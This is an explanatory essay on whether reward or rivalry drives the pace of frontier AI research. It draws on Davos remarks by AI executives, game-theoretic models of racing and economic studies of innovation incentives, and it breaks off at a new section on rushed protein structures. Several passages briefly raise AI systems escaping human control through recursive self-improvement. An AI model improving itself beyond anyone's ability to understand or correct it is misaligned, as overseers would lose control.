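# Does competitive pressure or reward drive the pace of risky AI research?

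## What could be driving the pace of risky AI research?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, buys computing power, trains a large model, tests it, sells access to it and starts on a better one. The people who run these companies say the work could do grave harm, yet they do it fast. Some observers attribute the speed to the size of the reward, and others to fear of rivals. Another explanation is that only new technology seems able to meet certain threats.

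In January 2026, two of these executives said publicly that they would rather go slower. At the annual meeting in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he answered. On a panel with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would take coordination, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Amodei thought that AI better than humans at everything might be one or two years away. Hassabis estimated five to ten, and Amodei said he preferred that timeline. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that a binding deal for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

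In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin from these remarks and ask why coordination should be so hard. They also quote Amodei as saying of a slowdown: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." They take the quote from a newsletter article written that week, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. The Forum's speech-recognition transcript and dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute the words to Hassabis. The transcripts are probably right, but the difference matters little because both men had already said much the same.

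Both companies kept building, apart from some partial pauses later in the year. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still named Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman as the three men racing hardest to build superhuman AI.

On the panel, Amodei said he worried about losing control of autonomous systems smarter than any human, bioterrorism by individuals, misuse by states, lost jobs, and dangers nobody has thought of yet. He and Hassabis both named AI systems that build AI systems as the development to watch. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and the fear is that it would happen too fast for anyone to understand or correct the results. Neither man thinks disaster is the most likely outcome. Hassabis called the technical problem of safety very tractable if researchers have time to work on it together, but he thought it would be much harder if separate projects race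 each other.

### Four causes

People who argue about the pace of risky AI research tend to conflate four causes. One way to distinguish them is to imagine removing one, keeping everything else the same, and ask what a developer would do next.

The prize is what a developer gains by succeeding: profit, market position, status, or the benefits of the technology itself. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. Hassabis talked more about curing diseases and finding new sources of energy. Without a prize, a company would stop paying for ever more expensive models, however many rivals it had, unless it needed the technology to counter a threat or feared what a rival would do with it.

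Competitive pressure is the part of the incentive that exists only because a rival could take the reward first. Stanford's business school reports that Hassabis has called the setting "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history (Stanford GSB, 2026). Without rivals, a developer would still build for the reward, but it could wait, because it would lose some months of revenue to another round of tests but not the market. Even the monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's model advances the technology some way before it stops.

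Competitive pressure depends on how much more coming first is worth than coming later. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) discuss this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. A first mover can keep its methods secret, lock in customers who find it hard to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent. A latecomer can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market, and the three acknowledge that these advantages may outweigh the first mover's. If they do, competitive pressure is weak even when the reward is enormous. If instead AI systems start to do the research and the leader gains a permanent lead, coming second may be worth very little.

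An outside threat that new research could relieve, such as a war or a pandemic, can justify a risk that would otherwise look reckless, because delay would also harm people. If all such threats disappeared, a company pursuing revenue would probably change little, but a government laboratory, or a founder whose real aim is to end a disease, would lose the best reason to hurry.

A hostile state with its own AI programme doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories. Amodei describes China as a competitor, but he also fears what authoritarian governments would do with the technology, so he sees a Chinese lead as a danger as well as a commercial loss. Askell and colleagues describe the extreme case in a footnote. Even with no prize in the ordinary sense, a company might race to build a system that it considers worse than no system at all, if it thinks a rival's version would be worse still.

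The risk that the research itself will cause harm slows developers down. Without that risk, they would go as fast as the reward and competition made worthwhile, and Hassabis and Amodei would have had little reason to wish for a slower pace.

A developer's own incentive to slow down is weaker than the danger warrants, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes hurt drivers, who can buy from another company, but they also hurt pedestrians, who never bought the car. Similarly, suppose a hurried training run adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and kill millions. A company that cares only about its own money weighs a thousandth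 of its value against what it gains by hurrying, and ignores the deaths. The harm it ignores is the hazard externality, where hazard means the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A developer with no rivals would ignore that harm too, so ending competition would not by itself slow the pace to what is good for everyone else.

### Competition is one of the incentives

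Competition and incentives can't be cleanly separated as drivers of the work, because competition is itself an incentive and usually requires a prize. An example with illustrative numbers shows how they combine. A developer can finish a model this year or next. Finishing this year costs an extra 20, while waiting a year reduces the prize by 5 percent. If there is a rival, it will take half the prize from a developer that waits.

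With a prize of 100 and no rival, the developer loses 5 by waiting and 20 by hurrying, so it waits. Adding a rival raises the loss from waiting to 55, so the developer hurries. With a prize of 10, it loses at most 5.5 by waiting, so it waits with or without a rival. With a prize of 500, it loses 25 from delay alone, so it hurries even without a rival. An observer would therefore blame rivalry after seeing only the first case, or the reward after seeing only the last. Determining which case describes frontier AI requires knowing the sizes of these quantities, which a general theory of motives doesn't provide.

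### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its choice if the others keep theirs. It can be bad for the players and still be good for the public. Askell and colleagues mention the price war, in which sellers would all earn more if they stopped undercutting each other, but customers benefit from the lower prices.

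In a model with two developers, each can slow down or race. The table shows one developer's payoff for each combination of choices. The other developer's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

A developer gets 4 from racing instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, so it does better by racing either way. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after the story of two suspects who each do better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Knowing that the rival has slowed down does not help, because the developer still gains more by racing.

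The game changes if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A developer that races alone still wins customers, but it also carries on with research that could destroy it, and that danger now outweighs the gain in customers. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, slowing down if the rival slows down (3 against 2) and racing if the rival races (1 against 0). This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both slow down and one in which both race, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so it slows down only if *p* is above one half. At 40 percent it races, although it would much prefer that both slow down.

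Both patterns can occur in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does while the risk is low relative to the profit from a better AI model. Once the risk is high relative to that profit, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Two companies could therefore start in something like the first game and move into the second as their AI models become more dangerous.

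Transformer describes the executives at Davos as caught in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down and none will do it alone, which is equally true of the coordination game. The two games differ in what a company would do if it knew for certain that its rivals had stopped, and nobody at Davos had to show that. If Hassabis meant his "I think so", it suggests a coordination game. Amodei's wish for an enforceable agreement sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least where China is concerned. He was more hopeful about the companies. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work that out. None of this is strong evidence, because executives don't have to act on what they say on stage, and they have reasons to sound careful whatever they would actually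 do.

Definitions in the literature can also blur the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Askell and colleagues start from the social theorist Jon Elster's definition of a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from universal cooperation, yet each does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". This definition describes only the prisoner's dilemma, but they replace the last phrase with "given what we expect others will do", which also covers the coordination game.

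The distinction affects which measures would work. In July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for "pacing" AI, or deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) reports that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. Tools that let each company check on the others might be nearly enough in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would achieve little without a penalty for any company that does not slow down with the rest.

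### Research speed, release speed and safety

"Pace" can mean research speed, which is how fast capabilities grow inside the developer, or release speed, which is how soon a finished model reaches customers. Both differ from the level of safety, which is how much testing, safeguards and security have reduced the chance of harm.

Hassabis has proposed that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch, and that the leading companies coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerge, Semafor reports. The 30-day requirement would delay release but not research, while a coordinated slowdown could also affect research. By July 2026, the US government had twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios, but such interventions do not in themselves prevent a company from training its next model.

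Whether delaying a release makes anyone safer depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh assume that all of it comes from developing the technology and none from using it. On that assumption, a developer that withholds a finished model but continues its research does not reduce the risk. The assumption fits their main example, an AI system that improves itself beyond anyone's control, but it fits less well with their other example, a system that enables bad actors to make a deadly pathogen. Those people must first get access to the system, so the date and terms of release matter a great deal.

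Safety can also improve without slowing research. Askell and colleagues give the example of a cap on a self-driving car's speed, which reduces performance but need not take engineers any extra time. Competition sometimes encourages safety too. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) describes market pressure on AI providers to offer stronger guarantees about safety, security and sensitive data. Other precautions do take time. Askell and colleagues say a responsible developer should be ready to delay a release and to abandon a research project that fails to meet a high safety standard. Their argument that racing erodes safety depends on the assumption that money spent on precautions would otherwise have sped up development. That is plausible for long rounds of testing, but less so for work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

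Research can also slow down without any change in motives. In the week of the Davos panel, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that a retreat from open research and shortages of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, were limiting how quickly the industry could scale up.

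## How strongly does innovation respond to the prospect of reward?

An inventor who gets no special reward will often lose money, because copying an idea usually costs much less than finding it. A company may spend ten years finding a drug that works. Once the drug is on sale, a rival can analyse the pill and copy it without having paid for the failed attempts before it. Competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of manufacture, and the first company never recovers its research spending. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives an extreme example. No profit-seeking company would run a costly trial to learn whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because it couldn't charge anyone for using the answer.

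Governments and other sponsors have several ways to reward inventors. A patent gives the inventor the sole right to sell the invention for a fixed time (20 years in the United States), so customers pay for the research through higher prices. A prize pays for a result the sponsor described in advance. In a purchase commitment, the sponsor promises to buy a product on stated terms if someone develops it. A grant pays for the work itself, and some funders deliberately tolerate failure. Inventors also work for reputation, which brings them the respect of colleagues and sometimes customers.

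### Market size and new drugs

It is hard to measure how much extra innovation a larger reward produces, because good drugs attract more buyers, so a large market can be the result of innovation rather than its cause. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem by using changes in the age of the American population, which drug companies did not cause. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded and the market for drugs that young people take shrank.

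Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and worked out what share of income each age group spends on each category. They calculated each category's potential market by holding those shares fixed and letting only each age group's total income change over time. They then compared the potential markets with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000. When a category's potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 percent. The number of drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold in the United States before rose by 4 to 6 percent.

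These figures make companies look more responsive to money than they are. A 1 percent increase in the potential market came with a roughly 4 percent increase in the actual market, so innovation rose about in proportion to actual sales. Acemoglu and Linn also warn that the extra drugs may be less useful than those companies would have developed anyway. Drugs with new ingredients responded most to the market at the time of approval and to the market five years later. Since approval comes 10 to 15 years after the research, companies seem to anticipate demand 10 to 20 years in advance.

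In a simple model, the response should be proportional. Suppose that the best drug in a category earns a profit of π a year until a better one replaces it, and that better ones arrive at a rate of *n* a year. At an interest rate of *r*, owning the best drug is worth π/(*r* + *n*). If each dollar of research produces better drugs at a rate of *a* a year, companies add research until the last dollar just pays for itself, when *a*π/(*r* + *n*) = 1, so *n* = *a*π − *r*. To take invented numbers, if a million dollars of research produces better drugs at a rate of 0.01 a year, the best drug earns $50 million a year and interest is 5 percent, then *n* is 0.45, or nearly one new drug every two years. Doubling the profit raises *n* to 0.95.

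In this model, the leading company does no research, and every company that does is trying to displace it. A larger market makes the lead more valuable and draws more rivals into the search for a better drug. The evidence on drugs therefore shows that companies respond to reward when rivals can take it from them, but not how much research a company without rivals would do.

Acemoglu and Linn also describe the economist Amy Finkelstein's work on three US policies that made vaccines more profitable. A 1986 policy introduced funds to insure manufacturers against lawsuits over certain vaccines. In 1991, health officials recommended that all infants receive a hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein found that the increases in profitability were associated with significantly more clinical trials of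 new vaccines against the diseases concerned.

### Patents and the length of cancer trials

The value of a patent depends on how many years are left when sales begin. Drug companies usually file at the time of discovery and then have to show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective. For cancer drugs, "effective" usually means that patients live longer, so trials take longest for the patients with the most years ahead of them. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials whose results came out in 2011. A private company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early, localised cancer. If a company filed its patent on the day each trial began, it would have 17 years of protected sales left after the short trial and 2 after the long one, before any extension.

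Budish and colleagues matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with data on how long patients survived. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread, who have a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent. Only about 6,000 were for localised cancers, which have a survival rate of about 70 percent, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

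This pattern could have other explanations, for example that early cancers offer fewer promising ideas for treatment. Leukaemias and lymphomas provide a test, because regulators accept blood-cell counts and similar measures, called surrogate endpoints, as evidence that a drug for them works. A company can therefore finish a trial without waiting to see how long patients live. Among these blood cancers, higher survival did not go with fewer trials, and there were 112 percent more trials than for other cancers with the same survival rate. A shortage of ideas for treating early cancers would not explain why the pattern disappears when trials can be short.

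Even a funder that cared only about patients would prefer quick projects to slow ones, other things being equal. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials, and found that the number of trials fell more steeply with longer patient survival when the trials were private. They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because the need for long trials kept treatments from being developed.

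Budish and colleagues give much better evidence that companies avoid research when the reward comes late than that longer patents would solve the problem. Managers who care too much about near-term profit would also avoid long trials, and the researchers can't separate that impatience from the effect of the patent term. They add that earlier studies found little evidence that stronger patent protection leads to more research.

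### Medals and money

The sponsor of a prize can choose the problem. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which tested farm machinery at its annual shows and gave 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939. The society announced most prizes a year ahead. The cash averaged about a third of the price of a single winning machine, so it could hardly repay the cost of developing one.

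Inventors still entered. When the society doubled the prize money for a type of machine, entries rose by about 7 percent, and each additional medal raised them by about 12 percent. The number of cash awards mattered more than their size. Doubling the number while keeping the average value the same raised entries by 23 percent. Larger awards were associated with slightly fewer entries. Inventors apparently wanted to be able to say that they had won. Their motive was partly commercial, since the society's approval was good advertising, so medals were not purely honorary rewards.

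Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, since entering a competition doesn't require inventing something. Over the whole century they found no reliable effect of prizes. They put more trust in the results for 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle and so couldn't aim them at whatever already interested inventors. In those years, doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1 percent, but an additional medal raised it by 8 percent. The number of patents that owners later paid £50 to renew, a sign that they were worth something, rose by 18 percent with an additional medal. Inventors did not seem to be merely switching from one type of machine to another. The evidence is fairly thin, because it comes from 17 years of shows and the effect on renewed patents weakens once the analysis allows for prize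 money.

Some prizes failed. In 1852 the same society offered £1,000 for a cheap substitute for Peruvian guano, an expensive imported fertiliser, and nobody won it, according to Nesta, the British innovation foundation. Inventors with something valuable to sell may not want a prize. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, and *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its prizes, reports that inventors of marketable items typically took out a patent and ignored the prizes.

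A sponsor can also refuse to pay. Brunt and colleagues recall the £20,000 that the British government offered in 1714 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but had to wait until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Vaccine makers face a similar risk when they sell to poor countries. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can insist on a price that barely covers the cost of each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory or not develop the vaccine. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In an advance market commitment, donors promise before the company invests that they will add to the price of a vaccine that meets set standards.

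Donors first tried an advance market commitment on a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the terms. Companies competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, and each received a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promised. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the estimated need of 200 million, secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. Tying the money to promised supply was important because, if the fund had only subsidized each dose, a company without rivals could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

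By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were receiving the pneumococcal vaccine, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. They also compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which donors bought for the same countries over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

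The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) grants that the programme increased supply but argues that it did nothing to accelerate research. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, and other manufacturers had begun work on theirs before the commitment existed. Pfizer and GSK, the only two suppliers until December 2019, received 82 percent of the money. They expanded their factories only enough to deliver the contracted doses, and the contracts were based on forecasts that were too low. From 2012 to 2014, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses, and 23 countries had to delay introducing the vaccine.

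Neither side is neutral, since Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped to design the programme and MSF had campaigned for the remaining money to go to a cheaper competitor. They disagree more about the price than about the facts. Kremer and colleagues accept that the vaccine was close to market when the programme began, and that the main challenge by then was to get factories built. They also say that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. MSF thinks the companies got more than they needed. Kremer and colleagues reply that a company might refuse an offer that covers its manufacturing costs, for instance because richer countries would then demand the same price. They estimate that $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse. However, both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues take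 this as a sign that at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

The programme is reasonable evidence that a promised market makes companies expand production, but it provides very little evidence on whether such a promise can bring a new technology into existence. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design differs markedly depending on how far a product is from market. In their earlier paper, they argued that a more distant target might bring larger benefits but would be harder to win political support for. Companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby, and politicians want results before they leave office.

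### Scientists who accept lower pay

The people who do a company's research are rewarded by more than its profits. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured how much pay scientists give up for the chance to do science, for example by publishing their results. Comparing the salaries of different scientists would be misleading, because the most able ones may get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern instead studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Those that allowed more science paid less. The pattern also held among jobs outside universities, but it depended critically on comparing offers to the same person.

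Stern's biologists did care about money, and they may differ from researchers in other fields. But if the work itself is part of the reward, some research will continue without profit. Lower profits would still reduce expensive research, because scientists who accept a lower salary can't also pay for the laboratory. Someone who works out of curiosity or for the respect of colleagues may also give as little thought to harming strangers as someone who works for a bonus.

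### When capability pays and harm costs nothing

Rewards affect both which research people do and how much they do. The people who most need a malaria vaccine have little money, so companies do too little research on one. Rewards also depend on what a sponsor or regulator can measure. Surrogate endpoints, which are measures used in place of outcomes such as survival, drew companies to blood cancers, where the measure seems to be a good one. For prostate cancer, doctors can measure a protein called PSA, whose level rises with the extent of the disease, but nobody knew whether a drug that lowered PSA would help patients live longer. Approving drugs on that basis could attract much research that helps nobody. A reward for AI safety that depended on a quick test would carry the same risk.

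Budish and colleagues describe the general bias as the ratio of an invention's profit to its value to society. Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of two projects, each costing 1. The first would make the laboratory's product more capable, and is worth 10 to society and 4 to the laboratory. The second would make the product safer for people who never bought it, and is worth 20 to society but only 0.5 to the laboratory. The laboratory will choose the first. If the market doubles, the laboratory's earnings from the two projects rise to 8 and 1, and the gap between them grows from 3.5 to 7.

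The equation *n* = *a*π − *r* does not include harm to outsiders, so in that model companies do the same amount of research however dangerous each advance is. If a company had to pay for an expected harm of *h* whenever it succeeded, *n* would fall to *a*π/(1 + *ah*) − *r*. With the earlier numbers and a harm of $100 million for each advance, *n* drops from 0.45 to 0.20. Companies would innovate less than half as fast, and they would have a reason to look for less harmful ways of doing it.

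There is some evidence that research changes direction when a product's drawbacks start to cost more money. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold at Sears, an American department store. Between 1960 and 1980 the air conditioners became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. During the 1980s their cost changed little but their efficiency improved a great deal, which the study attributes to higher energy prices. Manufacturers could sell efficiency to buyers, however, because buyers paid the electricity bills. If a product harms strangers, customers have much less reason to pay to prevent the harm, and the developer bears the cost only if a court, a regulator or an insurer imposes it. The vaccine funds of 1986 did the opposite by relieving manufacturers of a cost. That may well have been worthwhile, since vaccination also protects people who don't pay for it.

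A field can harm outsiders without moving too fast overall, because companies also fail to capture most of the good they do. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies keep only 2 to 20 percent of the value of their innovations, which by itself would make research too slow. In a field such as frontier AI, where customers pay for capability and much of the danger falls on others, the total amount of research could be too high or too low, depending on whether the benefits or the harms that developers ignore are larger. Either way, research is biased against safety work that customers won't pay for.

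## Does competition make innovators faster, and does the work get worse?

Economists have argued since the 1940s over whether a company innovates more when it has rivals. Joseph Schumpeter thought large companies with some power over their markets were the main source of progress. They can pay for research out of profits, and they have less to fear from the copying that makes invention unprofitable in a crowded market.

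Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist also has a reason to hold back, because a better product would replace one that already makes it money. A newcomer has nothing to replace. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose an incumbent earns 60 a year and would earn 100 with a better product. A newcomer with the better product would earn 50, because it would have to compete with the old one. The incumbent gains only 40 by inventing the product, so the newcomer will pay more for the research.

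Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that if a newcomer is about to succeed, the incumbent should compare the profit from inventing first with what it would earn after the newcomer's arrival, not with today's profit. Suppose the incumbent earns 60 today and would earn 100 if it invented the product first, but only 10 if the newcomer did. Inventing first then gains the incumbent 90. The newcomer would gain only 50, so the incumbent can outbid it. The incumbent has more to gain because a monopolist earns more (100) than two competing companies earn between them (60). It might even patent an invention just to stop the newcomer from using it.

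Gilbert and Newbery's argument depends on strong assumptions. Salant objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) that it works only if patents can't be sold. If they can, a newcomer that is better at research wins the race and can sell the rights to the incumbent. Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that research is certain to succeed. Jennifer Reinganum examined the uncertain case in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). An incumbent that spends more on uncertain research gives up its current profit sooner, even though the rival might have failed anyway. Reinganum found that the incumbent does less research than the challenger if the winner would take most of the market.

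How fast a dominant company moves therefore depends on how likely a rival is to succeed without it. In the example, the incumbent has 40 to gain when it expects to keep the market and 90 when it expects to lose it.

### Close rivals and laggards

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that competition speeds up innovation at some companies and discourages it at others. Suppose two companies share a market. If one has better technology, it earns 10 a year and the laggard earns nothing. If they are level and compete gently, each earns 5, so pulling ahead is worth an extra 5. If they are level and compete fiercely, each earns only 1, so pulling ahead is worth an extra 9. Fierce competition gives level companies more reason to innovate, because a lead lets them escape it. But it gives a laggard less reason to innovate, because catching up would raise its earnings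 to only 1 instead of 5.

In their model, a company pays *n*²/2 for research that produces improvements at a rate of *n* a year. A laggard also catches up by copying, at a rate of *h* and without paying. The leader's profit is π, and *c* measures competition, from 0.5 when level companies split all of π to 1 when they earn nothing. Each level company innovates at a rate of *x* = √(*h*² + 2*c*π) − *h*, which rises with competition. A laggard's own research produces improvements at a rate of *y* = √(*h*² + *x*² + 2π) − *h* − *x*, which falls as competition rises.

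If π is 0.64 and *h* is 0.4, moving from the least competition to the most raises *x* from 0.49 to 0.80 and lowers *y* from 0.40 to 0.24. It also reduces the time the two companies spend level from 45 percent to 29 percent, because level companies break away from each other faster and laggards catch up more slowly. Counting the free catching-up, the industry makes 0.887 improvements a year at the lowest level of competition, 0.924 when *c* is about 0.8, and 0.917 at the highest. Innovation rises and then falls, which economists call an inverted U. The curve is shallow in this example because the large changes in the behaviour of level companies and laggards nearly cancel out.

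Aghion and colleagues compared competition and patenting among 311 companies in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange, between 1973 and 1994. They counted the companies' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition by subtracting an industry's average profit margin from 1, so an industry with no profit scores 1. Patents rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, near the middle of the sample, and fell above that.

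A successful invention can itself reduce competition, making it hard to tell cause from effect. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that affected some industries before others, such as the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and still found an inverted U. Companies in more competitive industries were also further apart in productivity, and the curve was steeper where companies were close together, as the model implies. Measuring innovation by research spending instead of patents also produced an inverted U, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

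The inverted U became a central idea in the field, and Griffith and Van Reenen survey the work that followed in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. In *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, Hashmi (2013) found instead that more competition went with slightly less innovation among publicly traded US manufacturers. Hashmi suggests that firms were more evenly matched in British industries than in American ones, which would leave more discouraged laggards in the United States, but adds that differences in the data could also explain the conflicting results.

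An earlier draft of the same paper, Hashmi (2011), is a reason for caution. It found that more competition went with more innovation among US manufacturers, and explained this by supposing that American industries were more evenly matched, although it put the average technology gap at 0.49 in both countries. Hashmi described the results of both versions as robust to many alternative assumptions. Even the direction of the effect apparently depends on choices that careful economists could make differently.

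For frontier AI, the reasoning about incentives is more useful than the curve of British patents and profit margins, because nobody can tell from the British data where frontier AI would fall on that curve. If the leading AI developers are nearly level, stronger competition should speed them up, because each gains more by pulling ahead. A developer far behind may decide that catching up isn't worth the cost.

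### Why prize and rivalry multiply

A company with little competition for today's sales may still hurry because a rival could invent the next product first. The simplest model of this pressure is a contest in which each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the losers recover none of their spending.

If a company spends *x*, its rivals together spend *Y*, and the prize is *V*, its expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. It keeps adding money until one more dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of expected winnings, when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If all *n* companies are alike, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With a prize of 100:

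| Companies | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Total spending is the prize multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of companies, so it rises with the number of rivals. Going from two companies to four adds 25 to total spending when the prize is 100, and 50 when the prize is 200. Companies spend nothing without a prize and almost nothing without a rival. Because the effects of the prize and rivalry multiply, we can't attribute a fixed share of the spending to either.

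Each company spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the companies' total spending rises. Someone who watched only one company might conclude that rivalry reduces effort.

The contest determines how much effort companies make, but not when the invention arrives. Ten companies that spend 90 between them may be repeating each other's work. A lone company spends almost nothing because it is sure to win and gains nothing by winning sooner, which is unrealistic if the company wants to start earning soon.

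### When the invention arrives

Models of patent races also account for when an invention arrives. In the models of Glenn Loury (1979) and of Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), research gives a company a chance of success per unit of time. If *n* companies each succeed at a rate of *s* a year, the first success comes after 1/(*ns*) years on average.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 on the day somebody wins it, interest is 5 percent, and a company with a yearly success rate of *s* pays 500*s*² a year until the race ends. If its rivals' combined success rate is *S*, its expected profit is (100*s* − 500*s*²)/(0.05 + *s* + *S*). A lone company does best with a rate of 0.062, for an average wait of 16 years. With one rival, each company chooses a rate of 0.077 and the average wait falls to 6.5 years. Most of this reduction comes from having two attempts, since two companies that each kept to the lone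 company's pace would take 8 years on average, and their faster pace saves only another year and a half.

Doubling the prize also shortens the lone company's wait from 16 years to 10. With both a doubled prize and a rival, the wait is 3.4 years. Unlike in the contest, a company without rivals responds to a larger prize here, because it wants the money sooner.

Having more rivals can make a company work harder or less hard, depending on how it pays for research. In Lee and Wilde's model, as in the example, companies pay as they go, and each one speeds up when it has more rivals. In Loury's model, each company pays once at the start, and more rivals make it less likely to win, so it spends less. The invention still tends to arrive sooner, because more companies are trying.

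Past research doesn't improve a company's current chance of success in either model. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this is not really a race, because no company can ever pull ahead, so they all compete vigorously until one succeeds. If there is no uncertainty, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model, even a tiny lead can be decisive. The follower knows it would lose and drops out, and the leader can then behave like a monopolist.

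Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987) studied a race with several stages and an uncertain result at each. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder the closer they are to each other. This agrees with Aghion and colleagues' account of evenly matched companies, and suggests that rivals add the most speed when either could still win. A company that is behind may also switch to a long-shot method instead of spending more. None of these models includes a disaster that would hurt the winner and the losers alike.

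In these races, the invention is equally good however quickly a company makes it. In practice, an inventor can finish first by refining the invention less. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the worry that patent law encourages this by rewarding the first to file. Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that weaker patent rights could raise welfare by 46 percent, because companies would compete less and wait longer before patenting.

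### Rushed protein structures

It is hard to tell whether haste makes research worse, because few fields have an objective measure of how well someone carried out a project. One field that does is structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to study how scientists respond to competition for priority, the credit for publishing first.

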